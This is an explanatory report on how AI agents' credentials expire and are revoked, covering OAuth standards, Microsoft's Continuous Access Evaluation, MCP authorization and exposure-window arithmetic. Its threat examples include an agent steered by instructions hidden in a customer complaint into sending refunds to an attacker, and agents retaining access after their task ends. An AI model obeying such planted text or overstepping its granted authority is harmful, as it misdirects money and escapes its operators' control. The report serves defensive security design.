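# Expiry and revocation of AI agents' credentials, and re-checking permissions when tools change

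## Agent credentials and the exposure window

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on outside services, for example by searching a company's database or issuing a refund. The agent has to present a credential to these services, meaning data such as a token, key or certificate that a service accepts as proof that its holder may act. The agent usually has one because a person or organisation has lent it part of their authority. That authority should end when a time limit passes, when somebody withdraws it, or when a tool the agent relied on turns out to be unsafe. How soon it actually ends depends on mechanisms that engineers mostly designed for websites and phone apps, years before language models could call tools.

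People traditionally let software act for them by giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists problems with this. The application got far more access than it needed, and the user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application that used it. OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited and that agent protocols have since adopted, gives each application its own credential with its own limits.

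### From approval to hand-off

Suppose a customer-service manager asks an agent to go through a backlog of complaints, look up each order and refund the customers whose goods never arrived. The agent reaches the order system through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how agents find and call external tools. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a tool on the agent's own machine normally takes a credential from its local environment. For remote servers that control access, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies how the agent gets a credential. The agent's first request carries no credential, so the server refuses it and returns the address of information about the server's issuer, the party that creates credentials and can refuse to renew them. The agent opens the issuer's page in the manager's browser, where she signs in and approves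 the access. The issuer then returns a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token and sometimes a refresh token. The agent sends the access token with every later request to the order system. The order system is the verifier, the service that decides whether to accept a credential each time it is used.

The manager gave the agent a grant. A grant is the permission a person or organisation gives an agent, and one or more credentials then carry it. (OAuth documents also use the word for the code that the agent exchanges for a token.) One grant can soon require several credentials. For example, the refunds go through a payment company, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says the order server must not forward the agent's token there. The server needs a separate token from the payment company's own issuer.

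The agent then passes part of the work, checking courier records, to a second agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, describes two ways to give the second agent a token. The first agent can request a narrower token from the issuer, which keeps control in one place but adds delay, or it can use a token format that lets it derive a narrower token without contacting the issuer. Either way, the result is a delegation chain, a sequence of grants from a person to an agent and on to further agents. The manager's single approval has produced at least three credentials, or four if the issuer also gave the first agent a refresh token.

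South notes, however, that agents often act through the user's own session. The service cannot tell the two apart, so it cannot refuse the agent while still serving the user. Other agents rely on fixed API keys, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes as coarse in scope and revoked only manually and irregularly.

### Tokens and what a verifier checks

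An agent sends its access token to the verifier with each request. It sends its refresh token only to the issuer, and only to get a new access token when the old one expires.

Most tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*, define these as tokens that anyone who has them can use in the same way, so a copy works as well as the original. The issuer of a key-bound token ties it to a cryptographic key that the agent holds, and each request must carry a new signature made with that key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one such scheme, under which a stolen token is unusable by itself if the thief cannot extract the key.

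Verifiers also differ in where they check a token. A self-contained token states what the holder may do, under the issuer's signature, and the verifier checks the signature and expiry time locally. Other tokens only refer to a record that the issuer keeps, so the verifier has to ask the issuer about each one. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, point out that an issuer that answers every query can cancel a token by changing its answer, whereas cancelling a self-contained token requires some extra channel between issuer and verifier. A valid signature proves only that the issuer once made a statement, not that the issuer still stands by it. A token can therefore be "cryptographically valid and operationally unauthorized", a phrase that Lane (2026), in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, takes from an essay by Michał Piszczek.

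### Expiry, revocation and renewal

A credential expires at a time fixed when the issuer created it, without further action. The time from issue to expiry is the credential's lifetime, often called its TTL (time to live). Revocation is a decision to end a credential or grant before it expires, together with the means of making verifiers act on that decision. A verifier can check expiry against a clock, but revocation takes effect only if verifiers learn of it. Revocation can also be partial. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that if an issuer cannot revoke access tokens, those already in use keep working after it revokes the associated refresh token.

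This makes short lifetimes attractive, and Jones and Hardt recommend an hour or less for bearer tokens. But when a token expires, the grant behind it stays in force. If the issuer renews tokens on request, the agent can keep its authority until the issuer refuses a renewal.

How much a short lifetime helps therefore depends on who is misusing the credential. A thief who has copied one access token loses access when it expires, but a compromised agent, one that an attacker controls or steers while it still holds its own credentials, can keep renewing them. Binding tokens to a key does not stop a compromised agent either. Fett and colleagues concede that hostile code running inside a web application can use the signing key without extracting it, and they put that threat outside the scheme's scope. Much the same is true of an agent following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a customer's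 complaint, because the agent still signs its own requests.

| Who is acting | What they control | Effect of a short access-token lifetime | Effect of key binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a copied access token | One token | Ends the thief's access at expiry | Makes the copy useless without the key |
| Thief with a copied refresh token | Renewal, while the issuer allows it | Little, since the thief can renew | Makes the copy useless without the key, if the issuer bound this token too |
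| Compromised agent | Its tokens, its key and renewal | Little, until the issuer refuses to renew | None |

Short lifetimes still help somewhat against a compromised agent, because its last access token expires soon after the issuer refuses renewal. Each renewal also lets the issuer check whether the agent should keep its authority, though an issuer that renews automatically never does. Revoking tokens alone may not be enough. South distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which removes the agent's identity and entitlements, because an agent that stays registered keeps the trust relationships through which it could become a threat again.

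### The four parts of the exposure window

The exposure window runs from when an agent's authority should have ended to when it can no longer be used. For example, if the hidden instruction in the complaint makes the agent send refunds to the attacker's account, the window opens when the agent starts to follow that instruction.

No one has any reason to act until a person or a monitoring system spots the odd refunds. Someone then has to decide what to end, which is not obvious. Lane lists what a single compromised session may have left behind, including delegated tokens, new API keys, scheduled exports and even an extra administrator account. "Revoke the agent" could mean ending one token, or everything on that list along with every helper agent.

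The decision must then reach every verifier. A server in another region may keep using a stored answer from before the change, and one that checks tokens locally may never receive the update. Periodic updates also add a delay. Lane observes that in Germany's blueprint for a federated infrastructure across its sixteen states, the decision service polls for policy changes, so the polling interval determines how long an old permission can survive. He argues that the architects should record this interval as a security parameter. A success message from the issuer does not prove that a valid token was revoked, because under the OAuth revocation standard the issuer returns the same response for a token that was never valid.

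Finally, work already accepted may continue after a credential expires or is revoked. Refunds may be waiting in a queue, a connection opened earlier may still carry commands, and the second agent may be halfway through an export. Operators who act quickly can cancel some of this work, but they cannot unsend an email and may not be able to recover money that has left the account.

Lane reports a similar division by Piszczek, who separates the decision, its distribution, its enforcement and its effects on work in progress. Piszczek also proposes measuring the time from the decision until the last covered path refuses the credential. This is a better test than the issuer's response time, but it starts only at the decision, so an organisation could score well after failing for a month to notice anything wrong. Unlike revocation, expiry stops a thief who has only one access token from making new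 requests even if nobody notices the theft.

### Four events that open the window

Surapani and colleagues list many triggers for revocation, including credential leaks, abnormal calls, workflow cancellation and tool removal. Most fall under four kinds of event, which need different responses.

When someone steals an agent's credential, the exposure window opens as soon as the credential is copied. The theft may be hard to notice because the thief's requests look legitimate to a verifier. The agent has done nothing wrong, so its operator can replace the stolen credential and let the agent keep running.

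When an agent misbehaves, the operator has to suspend the agent itself, because new credentials would only go to the same misbehaving agent. The misbehaviour may come from planted text, corrupted memory or an error of judgement by the model. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping "suspended" and "retired" as states separate from deletion, so that the audit record survives.

An agent may keep its access after its task ends, even when no attacker is involved. For example, it can still issue refunds after the manager's backlog is clear. Surapani and colleagues note that a token may outlast its task or expire in the middle of it. An ordinary permission such as "read files" does not identify the task it was granted for, so an issuer cannot tell that the task is over unless someone reports it. The OAuth revocation standard is best suited to this case. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed it for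 applications to report tokens they no longer need, such as when a user logs out, and they state that it is not in general a countermeasure against theft.

Token systems handle loss of trust in a dependency less directly than any other event. A dependency is a tool, server, package, model or other component whose trustworthiness a grant relied on. Its trust status is the current judgement on it, such as approved, suspended or compromised. If an attacker takes over the courier-tracking tool, the agent may still be behaving well and its token for the order system may still be safe, so cutting off all access would be excessive. The agent's effective authority needs to change instead. This is what the agent may do now, which is never more than the ceiling set by its principal (the person or organisation it acts for). The agent might keep reading orders but lose the power to pay refunds based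 on courier data. An enforcement point, a component outside the agent that allows or refuses its actions, then has to apply the new limits.

### Why agents strain practices designed for people

The most obvious difference between agents and people is speed. Lane, citing Piszczek, writes that during a thirty-second delay in revocation, a person can take two or three meaningful actions and an agent can take hundreds. Asking a human to approve each call doesn't work at that pace. South describes an advertising agent that turns a single instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds, and he expects users to approve so many prompts by reflex. He suggests capping the number of operations a credential allows, to limit the damage even when revocation is late.

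Agents also run unattended. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that OAuth deployments often assume fairly short interactions, while an agent may keep working long after the user has left. Refresh tokens then matter more, and the person most likely to notice a problem is no longer there. Tabata also notes that companies have run background jobs with lasting access for many years. But a conventional service account, as Surapani and colleagues put it, runs a stable program against known resources, while an agent chooses its next step partly from whatever it has just read. Requiring fresh approval more often may leave agents with more access than before, because tired users may choose a broad "remember my approval" option.

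When an agent delegates work to another agent, a person's withdrawal of permission is less likely to reach the service that has to refuse the request. The helper agent's credential may identify the software and not the user. South calls revocation along such delegation chains largely unsolved, especially where agents have derived tokens without the issuer's involvement. Event-sharing standards may help, but only among services that adopt them.

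Finally, tools change after approval. In their review, Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email, or a server may rewrite the description the model uses to work out what a tool does. In both cases, the actions available to the agent change even though nobody has deployed new code. Surapani and colleagues argue that such changes should require fresh approval or narrower permissions. A credential's expiry date doesn't protect against these changes, because the issuer set it before they happened.

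### Kinds of evidence

Specifications define what a conforming issuer or verifier must do, but not how many deployed ones conform. Formal analysis can put a firm upper limit on exposure, provided its assumptions about clocks, networks and attackers hold. Measurements of deployed systems capture real delays, but much of that work concerns web certificates and leaked keys, and the delays for agents may be shorter or longer. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of one change on an agent's behaviour, but in settings built for the experiment. Incident reports cover only cases that were discovered and published, so they are a poor guide to frequency. Surveys record what organisations believe, or are willing to say, about their own controls.

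## What standards and vendor documents specify

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, uses capitalised words in its documents to show how binding a rule is. "MUST" allows no exceptions, "SHOULD" allows them for good reason, and "MAY" leaves the choice to the implementer. Many of the rules that would shorten an agent's exposure window use "SHOULD" or "MAY", so two systems can both conform and still differ by hours in how long they keep accepting a withdrawn permission.

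### Refresh and the revocation endpoint

Suppose that at 9:00 the customer-service agent receives a refresh token and an access token that expires at 10:00. If the manager withdraws her permission at 9:05 and the issuer does nothing until the next refresh, the agent keeps its access for another 55 minutes.

OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation (Lodderstedt et al.), a proposed standard since 2013, lets an application end a token before it expires. The application sends the token and its own client credentials to an address at the issuer called the revocation endpoint. The issuer checks the credentials, confirms that it issued the token to this application, and invalidates the token. The standard requires issuers to support revocation for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If the issuer is temporarily unavailable, the application must assume that the token still exists and may try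 again later.

The ownership check stops one application from cancelling another's tokens. It also makes the endpoint poorly suited to stopping a compromised agent, because the request must be made with that agent's own client credentials. The manager or the issuer can end the grant by other means, which the standard leaves to each issuer. Applications must be ready for a token to stop working at any moment.

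Revoking one token does not always revoke the related ones. An issuer that revokes a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it can revoke access tokens, but an issuer that revokes an access token may leave the refresh token active. If an operator revokes only the access token, the agent may use the refresh token to get a new one seconds later.

The order system may still accept an access token after the issuer revokes it. At 9:05 the issuer marks the agent's token as revoked in its own records, and at 9:06 the agent presents it. Because the token is self-contained, the order system checks it locally, finds a valid signature and an expiry time of 10:00, and allows the refund. Lodderstedt and colleagues also expect some servers to receive news of a revocation later than others. They ask implementers to minimise this delay but set no maximum.

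### Asking the issuer about each token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) specifies how a verifier can check a token with the issuer. The verifier sends the token and receives a record with one required field, "active", which is true or false. The record can also include the token's permissions, its expiry time and the name of the application. Before answering "true", the issuer must run every check that applies to the token, including whether it has expired, whether it has been revoked and whether this verifier may accept it. Introspection also works for self-contained tokens, so a verifier can read the permissions from the token and still ask the issuer whether it remains active.

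If the token is inactive, the issuer should not give a reason. This keeps the issuer's internal state private, but it also prevents the order system from distinguishing an expired token from one revoked because of an attack.

Without caching, the token revoked at 9:05 fails the next time the agent uses it, but the verifier must send the issuer a request for every request from an agent. Richer lets verifiers store answers to reduce this load, but warns that a revoked token can keep working in the meantime. Richer also notes that highly sensitive environments can turn caching off. The only fixed limit is that, if an answer includes the token's expiry time, the verifier must not store the answer past that time. A verifier that caches for as long as the standard allows is therefore no better protected against revoked tokens than one that checks tokens locally.

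### Status lists and stale copies

A verifier can also download the status of many tokens at once. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a scheme in which the issuer assigns each token a position in a long row of bits, then compresses, signs and publishes the row. The verifier downloads this list and reads the value at the token's position, where 0 means valid, 1 means revoked and 2 means temporarily suspended. Because one list can cover millions of tokens, the issuer handles far fewer requests than under introspection, and it does not learn which token the verifier is checking. Problems with revoking web certificates partly motivated the design.

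The document is still an Internet-Draft. The IETF's steering group has approved it for publication as a proposed standard, and in November 2026 it was with the RFC Editor, who prepares the final text.

A verifier first checks the token itself, and an expired token stays expired even if the status list marks it valid. The verifier then fetches the list, checks its signature and age, and reads the token's status. If the token's position is beyond the end of the list, the verifier must reject the token. If another check fails, such as the check of the list's signature, the verifier should reject the token but isn't strictly required to, so a service could keep accepting agents' requests while it has no usable list.

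The "suspended" value would suit an agent under investigation, since the operator can later lift the suspension. Looker and colleagues are wary of using it, however, because outsiders may be able to read the lists and learn something from any status other than valid or revoked. They suggest that revoking the token and issuing a new one may work better.

Caching delays revocation more with status lists than with the other methods described so far. A list can carry an expiry time, after which no verifier may rely on it, and a refresh interval, which indicates how soon a newer version may be available. The draft calls this interval "ttl", but it applies to the list, not the agent's credential. Looker and colleagues recommend that a verifier keep its copy for one interval after downloading it, which spreads the load on the server. For critical uses, the verifier can count the interval from when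 the issuer signed the list.

Counting the refresh interval from when a verifier downloads a status list, rather than from when the issuer signed it, can double the delay before the verifier learns of a revocation. The sample list in the draft has a refresh interval of twelve hours. Suppose an issuer signs such a list at noon, revokes an agent's token a minute later, and publishes the next list at midnight. A verifier that downloads the old list at 11:59 p.m. and follows the recommended method, counting from the download, keeps it until 11:59 the next morning, almost 24 hours after the revocation. If it counts from the signing time, it checks for a new list at midnight. A one-hour access token would have expired long before either time. A status list helps with such short-lived tokens only if verifiers refresh it every few minutes, and Looker and colleagues leave the frequency to each verifier.

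### Events from the OpenID Foundation's specifications

Introspection and status lists require the verifier to check for changes. In an event-driven system, the party that learns of a change sends a message to the others. The OpenID Foundation has approved three final specifications for such messages. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* describes them as the first global standards of their kind. The Shared Signals Framework covers delivery, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, and the third covers changes to account security.

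The sender, or transmitter, is often the issuer, and the receiver is often a verifier. They first agree on which events to exchange, about which users or devices, and how to deliver them. Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, writes that the framework lets both parties manage the stream of events and check that it works. Delivery is asynchronous, so the transmitter does not wait for the receiver to act.

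The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025) defines what an event contains. In one example, a "session revoked" event identifies a user, a device and an organisation. It also records the time and that a policy triggered the revocation, and includes one explanation for the administrator and another telling the user that the device no longer meets the rules. Another event, "token claims change", reports that a statement inside a token is no longer accurate. This event could be used when a manager narrows an agent's permissions without ending them, for example by no longer letting it issue refunds but still letting it look up orders.

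Most of this is voluntary. The OpenID Foundation describes CAEP events as updates that transmitters "may" send and that receivers "can" use to reduce the access of "human or robotic users". Sending a "session revoked" event therefore does not guarantee that the session will end, and a service that never subscribed will not receive the event.

The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (July 2026) sets the minimum features a product must have to count as compliant. It covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that start or stop meeting an organisation's rules, but a product need not support all three. None of these events is about a tool, so if an attacker takes over a courier-tracking tool, someone has to identify which agents relied on it and send events about their sessions or credentials.

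### Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation

Microsoft applies this idea at large scale in Entra ID, an identity service that many companies use to issue credentials to staff, software and agents. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security firm ERNW, shows that the product differs substantially from Microsoft's documentation.

Entra ID supports neither the OAuth revocation endpoint nor introspection. Microsoft says it omits introspection because an extra request on every call would be too expensive at its scale. Entra's access tokens are self-contained. An administrator who revokes a user's sessions ordinarily cancels only the refresh tokens, so a thief with an access token can keep using it for up to 90 minutes.

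Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) is meant to close this gap. In Microsoft's description, an application that supports CAE obtains an access token from Entra, and the administrator later revokes the user's sessions. Entra sends a revocation event to the service, for example Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. When the application next presents its token, Exchange checks the token, finds the revocation event for that user and refuses the request. It returns a "claim challenge", a response that tells the application to stop using its stored token. The application goes back to Entra, which re-evaluates all its conditions and asks the user to sign in again.

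Five changes trigger such an event:

- somebody disables or deletes the user's account
- the user's password changes
- an administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user
- an administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens
- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk

Services can also enforce rules about network addresses themselves, using a copy of the policy that Entra has sent them in advance.

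Microsoft pairs these checks with longer-lived tokens. It had tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk. An application can fail if it cannot reach Entra when its token needs refreshing. Microsoft reasons that tokens no longer need to expire quickly because events now end access when something goes wrong, so tokens in CAE sessions can last up to 28 hours instead of the default one hour. In one of Microsoft's examples, an application's token has 75 minutes left when Entra detects a breach of the user's credentials, and CAE blocks the application at once.

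The argument holds only if the events arrive. ERNW's testers triggered each documented event three times at four services, then sent a request every ten seconds until the service refused one.

| Change | Delay that Microsoft documents | Delay that Insinuator reports |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator revokes sessions or resets a password | Up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10–40 seconds at SharePoint and Teams, up to about 5 minutes at Exchange |
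| Entra detects high user risk | Up to 15 minutes | Often 2–5 minutes |
| User moves outside the permitted network addresses | None | None |
| Administrator changes a user's group membership | Up to one day | Not tested |

The testers acknowledge that three runs are too few to estimate the worst case, but the delays they saw were well within Microsoft's 15 minutes, which is encouraging for anyone who revokes a whole session. Narrowing access can take longer. Microsoft warns that a change in group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange, and advises administrators who cannot wait to revoke the user's sessions. An operator who wants an agent to keep reading orders but stop paying refunds may therefore have to cut it off completely for the smaller change to take effect.

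CAE's limited coverage is a bigger weakness than its speed. ERNW requested tokens for Microsoft's own services and found the marker for CAE support in 33 of the 740 services whose tokens it could read. Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and cryptographic keys, was not among the 33. Outside companies have no public interface for adding CAE to their own services.

A service's support for CAE is also not enough, because the application chooses whether to request a CAE token. A thief with a copied refresh token can request an ordinary token instead, unless Entra has bound the refresh token to a device. ERNW found that even Microsoft's own applications regularly request ordinary tokens. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) argues that, after more than four years, those applications should use CAE tokens whenever they can.

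The 28-hour lifetime is rarer than the documents suggest: in ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 services issued tokens that last that long. A thief who has one of these tokens and triggers none of the listed events could have more than a day of access instead of 90 minutes. Administrators can avoid this by setting any rule on how often users must sign in, which returns the token to its ordinary lifetime.

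### What Entra's rules mean for agents

Which Entra controls apply to an agent depends on how its developers chose to give it access. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, an agent that acts for a signed-in user receives a token issued to the user. CAE's user events then apply, but an administrator who revokes the user's sessions to stop the agent also interrupts the user. An agent can instead have its own identity, or a full user account with a mailbox. If it reaches a service with an API key, none of Entra's access policies apply.

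CAE covers much less for software with its own identity. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits it to requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's general interface to its cloud data. Fewer events trigger it, too. It takes effect when an administrator disables or deletes the identity, or when Entra rates the identity as high risk. CAE does not support managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft handles for the customer, and developers of other software have to opt in.

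According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, disabling an agent's identity prevents the agent from receiving new tokens. Microsoft does not specify when tokens the agent already holds stop working. At Microsoft Graph, disabling the identity may trigger a continuous access evaluation (CAE) event, if the agent's developer opted in and Entra treats the agent as it treats other software. Elsewhere, it is safest to assume that the agent's last token works until it expires.

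Administrators can also use a policy to block every agent in the organisation. Microsoft recommends running such policies first in report-only mode, which records what a policy would have blocked without blocking anything. This is sensible before a planned change, since blocking every agent can break services that depend on agents. Microsoft gives the same advice for incident response, where a trial period would leave the organisation exposed for longer.

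### MCP and documents still in draft

MCP's authorization rules take their methods for expiry and revocation from OAuth, which supplies short-lived tokens and a way to revoke them. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, analyse the revision of 28 July 2026, under which an MCP server that uses authorization acts as an OAuth 2.1 verifier. The agent must name the server it wants a token for, and the token is valid only at that server, so a thief who copies it cannot use it at another. The rules do not require a token's permissions to narrow as one agent passes work to another, and they provide no record of the chain from the last agent back to the person who gave the first grant.

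This restriction applies to servers, not individual tools. If the order server adds a tool that changes customers' bank details, the agent's existing token still names the right server. Whether the agent may use the new tool depends on the token's permissions and the server's own checks. Cancelling a task raises a similar problem, because OAuth revokes tokens and grants rather than tasks. Several tasks may share one token, which stays valid when one of them is cancelled and can't be revoked without stopping the others.

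These rules are based on OAuth 2.1, which is itself an Internet-Draft. The IETF warns that other documents may update or replace a draft at any time, and that each version expires within six months. Insinuator notes that an earlier proposal for a list of revoked OAuth tokens expired this way. The IETF drafts on agent authentication are subject to the same limits. A 2026 concept paper on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has even less authority, because it is meant for discussion and sets no requirements for products.

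### A gap analysis of multi-agent systems

Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for the security vendor VotalAI, also asked whether existing standards could contain an agent that an attacker fully controls. They considered four threats: an agent tricked into misusing its legitimate access, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions beyond its task, and a compromised helper agent. From these they derived eight requirements:

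1. Every agent's authority traces back to a grant from a person.
2. Each delegation can only narrow that authority.
3. A token works only for the software that received it.
4. Credentials have short lifetimes.
5. Keys and secrets change automatically.
6. Someone can revoke authority, and the revocation promptly reaches the enforcement points.
7. A tamper-evident record ties each privileged action to a delegation chain.
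8. Infrastructure outside the model makes the authorization decisions.

They then compared these requirements with four widely used ways of building or connecting agents. For LangGraph, they ran a real program with a scripted agent in place of a language model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of MCP. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements. MCP met the requirement for short lifetimes and partly met several others.

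None of the nine standards compared received full marks for revocation. Five received partial marks, including OAuth 2.1 and two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuit, that let an agent derive narrower tokens offline. The other four received none, including the standard for exchanging one token for another, which many delegation chains would use. The ratings are the researchers' own interpretations and are not entirely consistent, because MCP's revocation is rated partial in the comparison of frameworks but absent in the comparison of standards.

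The choice of standards matters more than any single rating, because the nine leave out the revocation endpoint, introspection, status lists and CAEP, which deal most directly with the sixth requirement. Introspection without caching would arguably meet that requirement wherever one issuer serves every verifier, since the verifier checks again on each request. The finding is more persuasive for delegation chains that cross several issuers, where none of the omitted documents guarantees that a revocation reaches everyone.

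Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker of about 160 lines to fill the gaps, and every tool call must pass through it. It refused a token derived from one they had revoked, and each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. But the broker both records and enforces revocations, so the test did not cover a remote verifier that has not yet received notice of one. The timing also excludes the network request that Microsoft considers too burdensome. VotalAI's commercial product applies the same principles but relies on customers' existing identity providers for revocation. For a customer that uses Entra, revocation would be subject to the delays and gaps in Entra's coverage.

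### Documents and deployments

Dantuluri and Sundi cite Zhou and colleagues' study of 7,973 live MCP servers, which found that more than 40% offered their tools without any authentication. Those servers may well conform to MCP's rules, because MCP makes authorization optional. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

Documents can also understate protection. Microsoft's main description of CAE lists four services that support it, and ERNW found 29 more. In earlier tests by Fabian Bader, which Insinuator summarises, Microsoft Graph sometimes refused ordinary tokens before they expired if an administrator had disabled or deleted the account. Microsoft promises this only for CAE tokens. Bader ran each test once, and an operator could not safely rely on behaviour that Microsoft has not documented and could change without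 notice.

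## Formal analysis of how long exposure lasts

Once an operator has chosen the intervals the specifications leave open, such as token lifetimes and caching times, fairly simple arithmetic gives the longest time that a thief or compromised agent can keep using the credentials.

### Combining expiry and revocation

Suppose an issuer creates a token with lifetime L, and a thief copies it at time a after issue. If nobody revokes the token, the thief can use it for L − a. The worst case is L, when the theft comes immediately after issue. If theft is equally likely at any moment of the token's life, the average is L/2, or 30 minutes for a one-hour token. An attacker who intercepts tokens as the issuer delivers them can use each one for nearly the full L.

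Under revocation alone, the token's lifetime is irrelevant. The exposure window is N + D + P, where N is the time until somebody notices, D is the time to decide what to do, and P is the time for the decision to reach the last verifier. When a system has both mechanisms, the window closes at whichever comes first:

exposure = the smaller of (L − a) and (N + D + P)

If tokens last one hour and revocation takes ten and a half minutes, a stolen token stays usable for about 9.6 minutes on average. Expiry lowers the average only slightly because it comes before revocation only for tokens stolen in their last ten and a half minutes. With five-minute tokens, expiry always comes first, so revocation doesn't shorten the exposure if the thief has copied only a single token.

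The formula assumes that the issuer refuses renewal, so expiry limits a compromised agent only after somebody has decided to stop it. If the issuer then refuses renewals without notifying the verifiers, the agent's exposure can reach N + D + L, because it may have renewed just before the refusal.

These formulas measure exposure only up to the last request that a verifier accepts, so they leave out work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that such work may finish without checking the token again, so even short-lived "heartbeat" credentials, which a controller must keep renewing, do not limit it.

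### A worked example

Suppose the customer-service agent makes two calls a second. Twelve minutes after the issuer creates the agent's token, an attacker either copies the token or takes over the agent with planted text. Somebody notices ten minutes later and immediately decides to end the access. A revocation takes 30 seconds to reach every verifier.

| Who is acting | What ends the access | Longest exposure | Most calls |
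|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a 60-minute token | Expiry only | 48 minutes | 5,760 |
| Thief with a 60-minute token | Revocation | 10 minutes 30 seconds | 1,260 |
| Compromised agent renewing 5-minute tokens | Refused renewal, then expiry | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| Compromised agent renewing 50-use credentials | Refused renewal, then the use limit | 10 minutes 25 seconds | 1,250 |

The total of 1,800 applies if the agent renewed its token just before the decision. If the agent renews only when each token expires, it gets its last token at minute 20, that token expires at minute 25, and the total falls to 1,560. A 50-use credential stops working after 50 calls, regardless of how much time has passed.

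In the last three rows, the agent or thief makes 1,200 calls before anyone notices. No mechanism in those rows can act earlier, because somebody has to know about the problem before they can revoke a token or refuse to renew it. Instant propagation would prevent 60 of the thief's 1,260 calls, while noticing in five minutes instead of ten would prevent 600. Ten minutes is optimistic for many thefts. If nobody noticed for a day, the compromised agent would make 172,800 calls before the choice between 5-minute tokens and 50-use credentials made any difference.

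Unlike the other three, the thief in the first row can be stopped by expiry even if nobody notices the theft. If the stolen token had lasted five minutes, the thief could have made at most 600 calls, half the number that the other three make before discovery.

### Leases and the cost of renewal

Short lifetimes add overhead, which *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) quantifies for files rather than permissions. In the paper, workstations keep local copies of files from a central server. The server grants a workstation a lease on a file, which guarantees that for a fixed term, say ten seconds, nobody will change the file without the workstation's approval. During the term, the workstation can reuse its copy without checking with the server each time. After that, it has to check again. When someone wants to change the file, the server requests approval from every leaseholder, and if one does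 not respond, the server waits until that lease expires.

A token resembles the workstation's copy because it records a permission as it stood when the token was issued, and revocation changes the original. But Gray and Cheriton's server delays the change until no outdated copy can still be in use, while an OAuth issuer reports success at once, even if some verifiers will accept the token for another hour. An issuer could adapt the lease rule by recording the revocation immediately but calling it complete only when every verifier had confirmed it or the last token had expired. That would not shorten the exposure window, but the operator would know when it had closed.

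The main trade-off is between the length of the term and the load on the server. If N clients each make R reads a second under leases of term t, each request to the server covers the read that prompted it and about R × t reads afterwards. The server therefore handles N × R / (1 + R × t) requests a second. For 10,000 agents that each make two calls a second, the formula gives these loads:

| Lifetime | Requests to the issuer per second | Most calls by one agent after the issuer decides to refuse it |
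|---|---|---|
| None (ask on every call) | 20,000 | 0 |
| 10 seconds | about 950 | 20 |
| 1 minute | about 165 | 120 |
| 5 minutes | about 33 | 600 |
| 1 hour | about 3 | 7,200 |

Most of the saving in checking traffic comes from the first few seconds of a lease. Gray and Cheriton found the same pattern in V, an experimental system at Stanford, where a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of what checking every read would need. Total server traffic was then within 5% of the level for leases that never expire. Their trace recorded one workstation recompiling a program, so the results for files that many workstations share come from the formula alone. They also expected short terms to work better on faster computers, because more reads fit into each term. By the same reasoning, a busy agent gets most of the benefit of caching from a very short-lived token.

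Renewing leases slows responses more when the server is far away. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten-second leases would slow responses by about 10% compared with permanent ones, and thirty-second leases by 3.6%. Renewing many leases in one request reduces this overhead. In *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues ran a simulation based on web traffic and found that grouping leases could cut messages at the server by 40%. An agent that holds several tokens from one issuer could likewise renew them together.

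Thirty-three renewals a second is a light load for one company's issuer. A provider serving a hundred million agents on five-minute tokens would handle more than 300,000 a second, which makes Microsoft's reluctance to add requests easier to understand. Designers of new agent systems disagree with Microsoft about how much checking is worthwhile. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers revoking access by refusing to renew five-minute tokens, but concludes that checking each token online is usually worth the added delay.

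### Clock errors and unreachable issuers

Leases and tokens both depend on clocks. A lease fails if the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's clock runs slow, because the server may then allow a change while the workstation still treats its copy as valid. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. Gray and Cheriton therefore have the workstation shorten the lease term by the time the lease took to arrive plus an allowance for disagreement between the clocks.

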